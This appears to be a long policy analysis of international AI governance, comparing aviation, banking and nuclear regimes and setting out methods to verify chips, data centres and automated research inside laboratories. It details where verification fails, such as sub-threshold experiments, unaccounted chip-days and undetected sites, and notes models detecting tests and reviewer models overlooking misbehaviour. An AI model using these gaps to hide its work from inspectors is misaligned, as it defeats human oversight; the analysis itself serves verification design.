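In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel has forty experts, who serve in a personal capacity and write an annual summary of the evidence without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting open to every UN country. The Assembly appointed the Panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

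The Dialogue first met in July 2026. According to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), American officials argued there that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open models as a public good that could reduce inequality between countries. The two governments were mostly discussing different subjects, and a meeting of almost 200 countries is poorly suited to deciding technical questions such as how to count agent-workdays.

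The Panel looks more useful because it could publish a yearly estimate of how far companies have automated AI research. Governments outside the American-led group would probably trust that estimate more than one from CAISI or OpenAI. But the Panel would have to rely on what companies chose to disclose. The only UN body that can bind every country is the Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

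### ISO, IEC and the Appia Foundation

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint committee called SC 42, whose members are national standards bodies. China's body takes part, and the American body runs the secretariat, so in a modest sense the United States already leads an international process on AI standards. OpenAI also contributes to the committee.

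SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should manage its use of AI by assigning responsibilities, assessing risks and keeping records. Private auditors certify companies that meet it. An auditor can confirm that a laboratory has a procedure for reviewing the risks of automated research, but the laboratory can pass even if the research is very risky. The committee could write a more specific standard, but ISO usually takes three years to produce one, which is a long time in this field.

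ISO standards sometimes gain legal force through trade law. Members of the World Trade Organization must base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, so a country that ignores an ISO standard for electric plugs, for example, may have to justify itself to its trading partners. But this duty covers only regulations on traded goods, and it would have little effect on a model that a company uses only for its own research.

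The Appia Foundation tries to make it easier to check whether general standards are met. The Linux Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts it, announced the project on 17 June, the day of the G7 lunch (Linux Foundation, 2026). The thirteen initial members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and industrial companies such as Siemens and Ericsson, but not Anthropic or Meta.

Appia plans to turn broad standards into testing criteria, and to let companies reuse evidence from their suppliers. If a developer shows that its model meets the relevant criteria, a company that builds a medical app on the model can use that evidence and test only its own part. Companies have a commercial reason to take part, because customers and insurers want proof. This incentive, Appia's main one, is missing where self-improvement happens, because the work is research inside a laboratory, and an unfinished model has no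 customers to ask for proof of how its developers supervised the agents.

### China's new organisation

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025, and 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records eight more signatories by the end of the month (Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam), bringing the total to at least 37.

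WAICO aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. The article also quotes the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, who called the organisation a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative and said every nation needed "a seat at the table". However, WAICO is outside the UN system, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). At the opening ceremony of the conference in Shanghai, Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years.

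The Next Web cites analysts who see WAICO as a body for developing countries outside Western frameworks. So far it looks more like a way to share technology than a regulator, and there is little sign that it plans to measure automated research. But if China measured its laboratories by a method that WAICO endorsed, and the United States used one from the Network, each government could say that its own developers complied, and neither could compare its results with the other's.

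*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposed a way around this division before WAICO existed. It describes three groups in which safety institutes could help write standards. The first is the countries that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI, which are mostly American allies. The second is the United States and China, possibly with the other signatories, and the third is open to the whole world. All three could work at the same time, with the institutes keeping the standards consistent.

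OpenAI's plan relies almost entirely on the first group. Starting there is probably fastest, since these institutes already know each other and most frontier laboratories are American. But it would be hard to persuade China later to accept a text that the allies had finished by themselves. The institutes could make this easier by sending early drafts of simple parts, such as the severity scale for incidents, to SC 42, where Chinese experts could comment on them.

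### Aviation

SiliconANGLE reported that Altman cited aviation, finance and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as models when he proposed his international forum in July. According to Constantin, the September plan cites aviation and financial stability. It leaves out the IAEA, the only one of the three models that involves sending inspectors into the sites being overseen. The United States and China both belong to the main institution in each of the three fields.

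The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member countries, sets aviation standards. Its council adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote. Each country then either applies the standard through its own law or tells ICAO how its rules differ. Countries must accept each other's certificates for aircraft and crew, as long as the issuing country meets the minimum standards.

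Since 1999 ICAO has audited the national regulators of all its members, leaving those regulators to oversee the airlines. In 2015 it publicly flagged a serious safety concern about how Thailand certified its airlines. ICAO had no power to ground Thai planes, but Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines. The United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which stopped Thai airlines from opening American routes. Thailand recertified its airlines, and ICAO lifted the flag in 2017.

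The duty to declare differences would also work well for self-improving AI. Governments would keep all their authority but would have to publish where their own rules fell short of the shared standard, so everyone could see which countries required incident reports by law and which only encouraged them.

Aviation's rules for investigating accidents would also work for AI. The country where a plane crashes leads the investigation, and the country where the plane was designed may take part. The purpose is to prevent another crash, not to assign blame. If an American company's AI agents hacked into a German hospital's computers, this arrangement would let German investigators work with American experts who understood the model.

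The G7 could also copy ICAO's rule that countries accept each other's certificates. *G7 France*, a volume published for the Évian summit, notes that countries have no agreed standards for testing the safety of AI agents before deployment, and suggests that G7 members accept each other's assessments for high-risk uses. Companies would save money, and governments with small institutes could rely on larger ones. But developers might all go to the most lenient assessor. To guard against this problem, ICAO's rule requires certificates to meet a minimum standard.

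The pressure that Thailand faced does not carry over to AI. Airlines need to land in other countries, which can turn them away, but a laboratory can use an AI system that does research in its own country for years without exporting anything that a foreign government could refuse. ICAO also audits national regulators, and most countries have no regulator responsible for what happens inside an AI laboratory.

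### Banking

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision brings together central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions. They agree on standards, such as how much capital a bank must hold to absorb losses. The committee is not based on a treaty, and under its charter its decisions have no legal force. Members are instead expected to write the standards into their own rules, which national supervisors then enforce on banks.

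Since 2012, teams organised by the Committee have compared members' rules with the agreed text and published grades, but this publicity has not made two of its most powerful members, the European Union and the United States, comply quickly. In 2014 the teams graded the EU "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades, and the EU has kept some of the exemptions they criticised. The Committee agreed on the last part of its post-crisis rules in 2017 and wanted them in force by January 2023, but American regulators had still not finished adopting them at the end of 2025.

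Even so, banks around the world hold much more capital than they did before 2008, in large part because of the Basel standards. Voluntary agreements between governments can change what companies do when national authorities enforce them.

The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries set up in 2009, watches for risks to the financial system as a whole. Its members agree to peer reviews, in which officials from other countries examine how well a member has carried out reforms. The board also publishes an annual list of the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide. Banks on the list must hold extra capital, and the requirement rises with a bank's score for size, complexity and links to other banks.

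That list is the most useful precedent finance offers for AI. The safety institutes could score frontier developers each year on their models' abilities and how much of their research they have automated, publish the list, and place heavier duties on developers with higher scores. A company near the boundary would know in advance what duties to expect. Peer review would also work. British officials could check how CAISI had calculated OpenAI's figures, and American officials could check Britain's figures for Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

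But bank supervisors had legal power over banks long before the Basel Committee existed. They could demand a bank's accounts, send in examiners and, as a last resort, close it. The Committee only had to bring their rules closer together. With AI, most governments would be agreeing on a standard before they had given anyone the power to enforce it.

Markets also help bank supervisors, but they may not help AI regulators in the same way. Lenders charge more to a bank that looks short of capital, so a poor grade can cost it money. Investors might instead favor a laboratory that reported faster automation than its rivals.

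### Nuclear energy

Nuclear safeguards are much stricter. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA checks on all their nuclear material. Each country declares what material it has and where it is kept. Inspectors then measure the material, take samples, seal containers and install cameras to see whether anything has gone missing. If a country breaks its obligations, the agency's board can report it to the Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006.

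A country can describe its declared nuclear work accurately and still leave other work out. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear work. The IAEA responded with an additional protocol, which requires countries that accept it to give inspectors more information and access to more places.

Declaring first and checking afterwards could work for AI. A developer would declare its large training runs and the research its AI agents did, and inspectors would compare the declaration with records of how the developer had used its chips. The Iraqi case suggests that inspectors would also need a way to look for undeclared projects. An AI inspectorate would want its own scientists, as the IAEA has, because inspectors who rely on the developer to explain everything cannot find much that the developer wants to hide.

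The exemptions in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty are the worst part of it to copy for AI. The treaty does not oblige the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) to accept IAEA safeguards, and the agency inspects only the civilian sites they offer. Most frontier AI laboratories are in the United States, and their closest rivals are in China. If an AI agency exempted the leading powers in the same way, its inspection rights would be strongest in countries with almost nothing to inspect. It would instead have to apply the heaviest checks to the countries most able to refuse them.

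AI is also harder to count than plutonium. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount from which a country might make a bomb, and that material has to be physically moved, whereas a trained model is a file that people can copy in minutes. Chips are easier to count because they are physical objects too, but a building full of them looks much the same whether they are running a shopping website or designing the next model.

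### Should governments wait until a standard is enforceable?

Brookings argues that the G7 should accept the companies' offer only if governments and civil society join the work and the framework is enforceable. Altman himself told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." The companies want uniform rules because different rules in each country would split their market, and Amodei asked the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter". A purely technical standard would give the companies that uniformity and let governments appear to act without holding anyone to account.

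Many useful standards are voluntary, so Brookings overstates its case when it writes that voluntary compliance makes the outcome "only a suggestion, not a standard". A shared method for calculating AI's part in research would be valuable even to a government that had not yet passed a law. The behavioural standards Brookings proposes also address a different problem. They would cover competition, outside developers' access to models and computing power, and audits of how companies treat the market, so a laboratory could meet all of them while handing its research over to AI.

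Still, Brookings is right that voluntary standards are weak, and the Hiroshima reports are a fair example. Brookings offers two precedents from finance for getting better compliance. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to combat money laundering, publicly lists countries with serious failings, which makes banks elsewhere wary of dealing with them. Basel's capital rules bind banks through national regulators.

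Neither body had this influence at the start. The Task Force published its first blacklist in 2000, eleven years after it was founded. Central bank governors founded the Basel Committee at the end of 1974, not after the 2008 crisis as Brookings says, and its published grades came almost four decades later. In aviation, ICAO's founding convention dates from 1944, 55 years before its compulsory audits. In nuclear energy, the IAEA opened in 1957, thirteen years before the treaty that requires most countries to accept full safeguards. If governments had waited until they could enforce everything, they might have had no organisation to strengthen later.

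This history is the best argument against waiting. Wyckoff (2025) argues in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that only a network of separate efforts can respond to AI's rapid development, and that governments should expand the existing ones and bring more countries into them instead of merging them into a central authority. On that view, the overlap between the Network, ISO and the others is partly a strength, since a delay at one need not stop the rest. But several bodies measuring the same thing in different ways would defeat the purpose of a standard, so they would need to share at least the definitions.

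In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working on a standards body with its rivals. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that they were exploring a self-regulatory organisation modelled on the American regulator of brokers and investment firms. That description fits the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for its members and can fine or expel them. FINRA works because the law requires most firms that sell securities to the public to join, and because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. To copy FINRA in full, the companies would have to ask Congress for something close to what Brookings wants. Under a purely private version, with no legal requirement to join and no government supervision, a company could leave if it disliked a ruling.

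A standard that starts as voluntary could become binding too late, because the older institutions took decades to acquire their powers and OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Governments could accept the companies' help now and also set a date for enforcement. The safety institutes would publish a first version of the measurements within months, and each G7 government would commit to making the reports compulsory by, say, the end of 2027. A fixed date would also give the companies a reason to raise practical problems early, while the institutes could still change the text.

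## Could countries check each other's chips and data centres?

Compulsory reports reassure other governments only if those governments can check that the reports are true. If an American company declared that AI led a tenth of its research, Chinese officials would have little reason to believe it, and American officials would be just as wary of a Chinese company's claim. Most proposals for checking such claims start with chips, because frontier developers need thousands of them and inspectors can count them.

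According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to confirm both that a country's declared chips did the work it said they did and that the country has no large stock of undeclared chips. Both checks have to work well, because a government that wanted to cheat would exploit the weaker one.

### How many chips would a secret project need?

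Imagine an agreement that banned training runs above 10²⁶ operations. A chip like the H100 delivers about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so a run of that size takes:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

2.5 × 10¹¹ ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

A developer with 100,000 chips would need 29 days to reach this limit. With 10,000 chips it would need more than nine months, and with 1,000 almost eight years. To enforce it, inspectors would mostly have to find sites with tens of thousands of chips. The 10²⁴ limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is much harder to enforce, because a site with 1,000 chips could reach it in 29 days.

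These are the main ways to look for such sites and check what they do:

| Method | Who has to cooperate | What it shows | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Chip makers, sellers and owners | How many chips exist and who should have them | Possible within about a year |
| Location checks by signal delay | Chip makers and owners | Roughly where a working chip is | Early prototype; possible within about a year |
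| Satellite images | Nobody | Large data centres | In use |
| Electricity records | Power companies or the host government | Sites with heavy, constant demand | Usable for rough detection |
| On-site inspection | Host government and operator | Which chips are at a site | In use |
| Meters built into chips | Chip makers, with designs both sides trust | How much computing each chip did | Years away |
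| Network taps and repeated work | Operator and both governments | Whether the declared work is what ran | Design stage |

### Counting the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes concentrating on tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. One reason is that developers are getting better at training a single model across several sites, so a country could spread a large project over buildings that each look unimportant. Another is that a few companies dominate the supply chain. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory that goes with them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines.

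A registry would record each chip's serial number at the factory and add an entry whenever someone sold, shipped or installed the chip. Inspectors could then compare the entries with the chips they found at a site. Factories, sellers and owners would have to report, and governments would have to share the records.

This would work much better for new chips than for those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them, and the two authors think further work could trace all but roughly a million. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, despite American export controls. A single system with that many H100s could finish the 10²⁶ run in about a week.

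Spot checks could show whether the registry was accurate. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests that American officials pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. An owner who had smuggled a chip abroad would struggle to get it back in time. If 5 per cent of a company's chips had left the country, 60 random requests would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. The burden on owners would be small, since data centres already replace chips that fail. But the scheme is designed for American exports. China would be unlikely to send its best chips to an American embassy, so an agreement between rivals would need a neutral place to send them.

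Officials could also check a chip's location remotely. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of ten milliseconds means the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. Using several servers can narrow the area. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is very little for the industry. The chip has to be running and connected to a network, so the method cannot track chips stored in a warehouse or being shipped. A capable government might also interfere with the timing, or extract the secret key so that another device could answer in the chip's place.

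The American chip industry disagrees about whether tracking is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking rules in a proposed US law, the Chip Security Act, "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Yet Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Representative Bill Foster that it could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, has nothing in writing, but his account is believable because Nvidia is already developing similar location checks. Under an international agreement, the harder problem would be deciding who runs the servers that check locations. China would hardly accept Nvidia's word on where Chinese chips are, so each side would probably want its own servers.

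### Looking from outside

Countries can look for data centres by satellite without anyone's permission, and cooling equipment is the best sign of one. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that a site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat. It needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place next to a building of only about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. One image classifier they cite found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. They caution that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

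Electricity records give similar information. Most commercial buildings use less power at night, while a data centre's demand stays high and flat. An analyst with the power company's records could list the sites with constant heavy demand and rule out those with a known purpose. The world may have only several hundred to about 1,300 data centres above 10 megawatts, although cryptocurrency mines and some factories have the same flat demand. A 100-kilowatt data centre, enough for 100 H100s, would be hard to pick out among millions of ordinary commercial customers. A government hiding a site would also be unlikely to hand over the records.

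Satellites are a reasonable way to enforce a limit of 10²⁶ operations, because a site just large enough to spot would need most of a year to exceed it, giving analysts time to find the site. They are a poor way to enforce a limit of 10²⁴, because a building that looks like a supermarket could exceed it in a month. Even the larger sites might go undetected if a government works hard to conceal them. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the largest would be difficult to hide.

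### Going inside

On-site inspection is the most mature method for finding out which chips are in a building. The operator sends the inspectors a floor plan and a list of serial numbers. The inspectors then visit, compare a random sample of chips with the list, photograph what they find and report any discrepancies. If the agreement allows it, they leave cameras to check that the chips aren't moved. Scher and Thiergart think countries could start inspections immediately if inspectors got access.

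Inspectors also have to check that the machines work. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme included showing inspectors non-working replicas of servers that had already left for China. A live video tour, in which the inspector tells staff where to point the camera, is cheaper than a visit but easier to fake. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using remote checks routinely and saving visits for high-risk sites or suspicious results.

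Inspectors visiting a data centre can see what equipment is there but learn little about what it has been doing. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose "compute accounting", in which the operator logs every job and the chip-days it used. Inspectors then verify enough of the log to show that the chip-days left unexplained are too few for a violation.

The lower the limit on the size of a run, the less computing an operator can be allowed to leave unaccounted for. A data centre with 100,000 chips has three million chip-days in a 30-day month. If the operator can account for 98 per cent of them, 60,000 are left over. A secret run using only those leftover chip-days would take four years to reach 10²⁶ operations, but the operator could complete two runs of 10²⁴ every month. Baker and colleagues would use sensors such as power meters to estimate the chips' total computing, which would make it harder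 to leave jobs out of the log. Jobs small enough to fall within the sensors' margin of error could still go undetected.

A meter inside each chip would be more precise. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and they would not stop an owner determined to cheat. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 hardware mechanisms and concludes that the ones a treaty most needs, including tamper-resistant meters, are the least mature. It cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop such a meter, and that it would take four more years for enough of the new chips to enter use. If they started now, the meters would be widespread between 2032 and 2034.

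Trust is another obstacle. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that nobody can fully examine a finished advanced chip without destroying it. China and the United States would each have to trust that the other's meter only counts. Harack and colleagues think equipment outside the chip is more promising, because both sides could inspect it and engineers might have it ready after several months of focused work.

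### Checking the work without seeing it

Frontier data centres hold models worth billions of dollars, the methods used to build them and customers' private data. Some also do military or intelligence work. An inspector with full access could steal any of this information, and a government might reasonably prefer having no agreement to taking that risk. Even if inspectors only counted chips, a rival would learn how much computing power the country could use in a conflict.

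The main technical answer uses hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a piece of data. Changing the data changes the hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a device that would hash everything entering or leaving a data centre. With the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose, the process would go like this:

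1. The device calculates a hash of each record that passes through the cables and sends only the hashes to the inspecting country.
2. The operator stores the full records.
3. The inspecting country later picks some of the hashes at random and asks to have the records behind them checked.
4. The operator loads those records into a data centre that both countries built and guard together. Computers there confirm that the records match the hashes and run the declared work again.
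5. The inspecting country learns whether the work matched the declaration and followed the rules, but does not see the records.

Inspectors need to check only a random sample of records. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks give a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator who has misreported one record in a thousand, however much data the site handles. To protect the operator, a passive splitter on the optical cable lets it see everything sent to the inspectors and confirm that only hashes are leaving. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost roughly as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

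However, the device only helps if no other cable or transmitter connects the data centre to the outside, so inspectors would still need physical access. Repeating the work is also difficult, because the same model can produce slightly different results from the same input, and a cheat could hide information in those differences. The neutral data centre may be the hardest part politically. It would be a major target for spies because it would have to handle copies of both countries' most valuable models, and the two governments would have to agree on where to put it.

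Scher and Thiergart describe a cruder method that doesn't require inspectors to see any code. The operator divides its chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections can carry a model's text answers but not the data that chips exchange in a large training run. Inspectors only have to check the cables and make sure nobody changes them.

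Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centres away from sensitive sites, such as those with advanced military hardware, so that a later inspection doesn't expose anything else. This non-technical precaution is among the best protections, and it costs little if governments take it before they build, whereas moving a data centre afterwards is expensive.

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that countries could not yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. The tools were still not ready in December 2026, as David (in Somerville) (2026), who is not an expert in the field, reports in his overview *Recent work on AI workload verification*. If countries agreed to pause training today, he writes, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. It is much easier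 to confirm that a building has no power than that it is doing only permitted work. A total halt is therefore the easiest agreement to check, but it is also one of the hardest to get governments to sign. Better tools would make milder agreements possible, and Chinese researchers are also interested in developing such tools. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper with American and Chinese contributors, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that verification could widen the scope for the two countries to cooperate.

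### What a cap on training runs would miss

Even with perfect verification tools, a cap on the size of a single training run would be a poor way to limit self-improvement, because a laboratory can use the same 2.9 million chip-days for other kinds of research.

A laboratory could run many small experiments, since the draft treaty requires no approval for a run below 10²² operations. A run just under that size takes about 290 chip-days, so 100 chips can finish one in three days. A laboratory with 100,000 chips could run 1,000 of these experiments at once and about 10,000 in 29 days. Together they would use as much compute as a forbidden run of 10²⁶ operations, but the laboratory would not have to report any of them. Scher and colleagues' separate ban on research is meant to cover this gap, but inspectors could not enforce it by counting operations.

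The laboratory could also use its chips to run research agents, which would not count towards a training limit because it involves no training. If each agent kept one chip busy, 100,000 chips would support 100,000 agents around the clock, or 300,000 of OpenAI's eight-hour agent-workdays every day. The real number would depend on the model and how efficiently the company ran it.

Several of the hardware checks would do little to detect or limit AI agents that are developing their own successors. Slow connections between groups of chips would not hold agents back, because agents mostly send each other text. A single group of 128 chips could also finish one of the small experiments on its own in a little over two days. Ansari reports that software for classifying workloads has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in tests where nobody was trying to fool it. But inspectors could not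 use it to tell whether an agent is writing code for a customer or for its own successor.

Cankaya and colleagues designed their device to tap traffic between a model and outside customers, to stop a company from getting the results of secret work out of the building. A model that helps build the next model in the same data centre has much less to send out. The researchers also plan to tap the connections between chips, which would help in that case.

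Scher and Thiergart foresaw part of this problem in 2024, when they wrote that international rules might eventually have to focus on running models, or on the training that follows pretraining. A standard could do this by having companies declare how they divide their compute. Suppose a developer declares that 40 per cent of its chip-days went to serving customers, 35 per cent to training and experiments, and 25 per cent to its own research agents. Inspectors could check the total by counting chips, and they could check the customers' share against the hashed traffic, as long as the company had not disguised its own agents as customers. The split between the other two would be much harder to confirm, because both run on the same chips and their traffic may never leave the building. To confirm that split, and to find out what the agents were working on, inspectors would need to see the research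 itself.

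## Could anyone check the research inside a laboratory, and in time to act?

Self-improvement happens largely through internal deployment, so inspectors would have to monitor what AI agents do on a company's own network, often months before the company releases anything.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 methods that could help governments police AI research. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which drafted the treaty on superintelligence, and assumes a similar agreement that bans some AI research. Governments could use many of the same methods to check what companies report under a milder standard like OpenAI's.

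### Why research is harder to check than hardware

Research can leave very few physical traces. Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett of the new methods behind two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese DeepSeek-V3. Developers worked out about half of those methods with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. The draft treaty would let anyone keep 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, so developers could have worked out about half of the methods on unmonitored machines.

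Many ideas that do well in a small experiment fail on a large model, so a developer usually has to test them at a larger scale, where the work is harder to hide from inspectors. But nobody has established publicly how much frontier research depends on large experiments.

Inspectors who can read the work may still misjudge it, because the same research often serves both safety and capability. Suppose AI agents build a better test for catching models that fake their results. The company could use the test to reject an untrustworthy model or use the scores as rewards to train a more capable one, and the code would look the same in both cases.

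The company under inspection produces most of the evidence. It keeps the logs, decides what to call each project and knows which employees it would need to keep away from inspectors to hide something. Inspectors can compare a chip owner's records with those of the factory and the seller, but nobody outside the laboratory has a second set of experiment logs.

Automation makes research harder to check in some ways, because people can copy an AI researcher in minutes and hide it much more easily than a human researcher. It also makes some checks easier, because agents do most of their work in text that a company can store. Scher notes that close monitoring of AI systems also raises fewer legal and moral objections than close monitoring of people.

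### What each method could establish

Nobody has tried most of these methods on an AI laboratory, so the costs here are rough judgements.

| Method | What it can establish | Cost | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection and rewards | That a secret project exists or a report is false | Low | Low |
| Intelligence gathering | Signs of secret hiring, chip rental or planning | High, but large states already pay it | High |
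| Interviews | Whether researchers' accounts fit the records | Low | Moderate |
| Short-notice inspections | What is on the computers at a suspected site | Moderate | High |
| Automated code review | Whether declared code contains forbidden methods | Moderate, after development | Moderate |
| Resident auditors | How a laboratory really makes decisions | High | Very high |
| Monitoring of staff devices and workplaces | Whether researchers do undeclared work | Moderate | Very high |
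| Records on request | Whether reports match notes, code and compute logs | Low | Moderate |
| Signed statements by staff | Who is responsible for a false report | Very low | Low |
| Review of research plans and results | Whether declared projects fall within the rules | Moderate | Moderate |
| Model evaluations | Whether a model has improved more than expected | Moderate | Moderate |
| Monitoring of agents' work | Whether agents on known chips do forbidden research | High, after development | High |

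Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective at finding secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft treaty would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families and void any contract that forbids them to speak, though Scher and colleagues warn that cash rewards could look like paying citizens to defect. Automation weakens this method because it makes teams smaller, leaving fewer potential whistleblowers. If each member had a 1 per cent chance of reporting the project in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be 87 per cent for a team of 200, but only about 10 per cent for a team of ten.

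A small team of inspectors could interview all the technical staff of the leading AI companies every year. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are about 5,000 of them. A pair of inspectors holding two interviews a day, 200 days a year, could interview 400 people, so 13 pairs would be enough. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at the sites they visit. To prevent abuse, an official from the researcher's own country could sit in, but few people would reveal a secret state project in front of that official. Lie detectors would add little, because scientists have not shown that they screen people reliably.

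If a tip looks credible, inspectors need a way into the site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the host cannot refuse. No member has ever used this right. The draft treaty has a similar rule and would give the host 24 hours to open the site. But the treaty's executive council would have to approve the inspection by consensus, and since the council would start with only the United States and China, each could block an inspection of itself. The host could also delete many files in 24 hours, even with officials outside searching everyone who leaves.

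For laboratories that declare their work, Scher prefers automated checks. An AI reviewer would read the code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only possible violations to inspectors, such as a new training algorithm, so the company could keep its other secrets. At a laboratory where AI writes nearly all the code, probably only another AI could read it all. Inspectors would still have to check that the company had submitted everything and that nobody had tricked the reviewer. They would also have to trust the reviewer. If the reviewer were the laboratory's own model, a flaw that made the model misbehave could also make it overlook the misbehaviour.

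Scher and Thiergart suggest building AI systems that refuse to violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for 2024 systems after a few years of work, but perhaps extremely difficult for more capable ones.

Resident auditors could notice things that logs don't record, such as a manager who approves every request without reading it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The draft treaty would place American and Chinese auditors in selected high-risk organisations, which is among the most intrusive forms of verification. Monitoring software and secure rooms without personal phones would make it harder for staff to evade the auditors, but Scher warns that governments could misuse such tools for political repression.

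Checking paperwork would be much cheaper. A laboratory could keep meeting notes, code changes and compute logs for inspectors to request, and several employees from different divisions could sign a statement that it was doing no forbidden research. American law already requires chief executives to certify their companies' accounts, with criminal penalties for false statements. A determined cheat would sign anyway, but could not later blame a misunderstanding. Requiring researchers to register their plans in advance would also make them less likely to break the rules by accident.

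Inspectors could also test the models. If a model is much better than the declared research would explain, the company may not have declared all of its research. But developers cannot reliably predict how much a given change will improve a model, and models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, so a surprising score would only be a reason to investigate.

The methods that rely on known chips face the problems with hardware checks already described, but it would be especially useful for inspectors to review the code for every large training run and look for undeclared techniques. A secret team might discover something on a few chips, but it could not use the discovery on a large monitored cluster without exposing itself.

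It could still use the discovery in a data centre that inspectors don't know about, which Scher considers the hardest problem. Until AI can do research well, a secret project needs both chips and rare experts. After that it needs only chips, and this change is already under way. Scher expects a ban to help anyway, because most people and companies obey the law, and guesses that frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level.

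### Outside assessors under a voluntary standard

OpenAI's standard would be easier to check because it would not ban any research. Assessors would only have to check whether a company's figures were right. METR learned a lot in its eleven weeks at Anthropic because the company invited it in and shared internal data. On a similar visit, assessors could test a company's main figure. Suppose a company lists 20,000 research tasks and reports that AI led 26 per cent of them. If assessors rated 400 of those tasks, chosen at random, they could estimate the true share to within about four percentage points.

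That check would miss any task the company had left off the list. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) distinguishes in the same way between the correctness of a declaration and its completeness. The assessors could test completeness by using compute accounting and asking the company to explain any chip-days the listed tasks did not cover.

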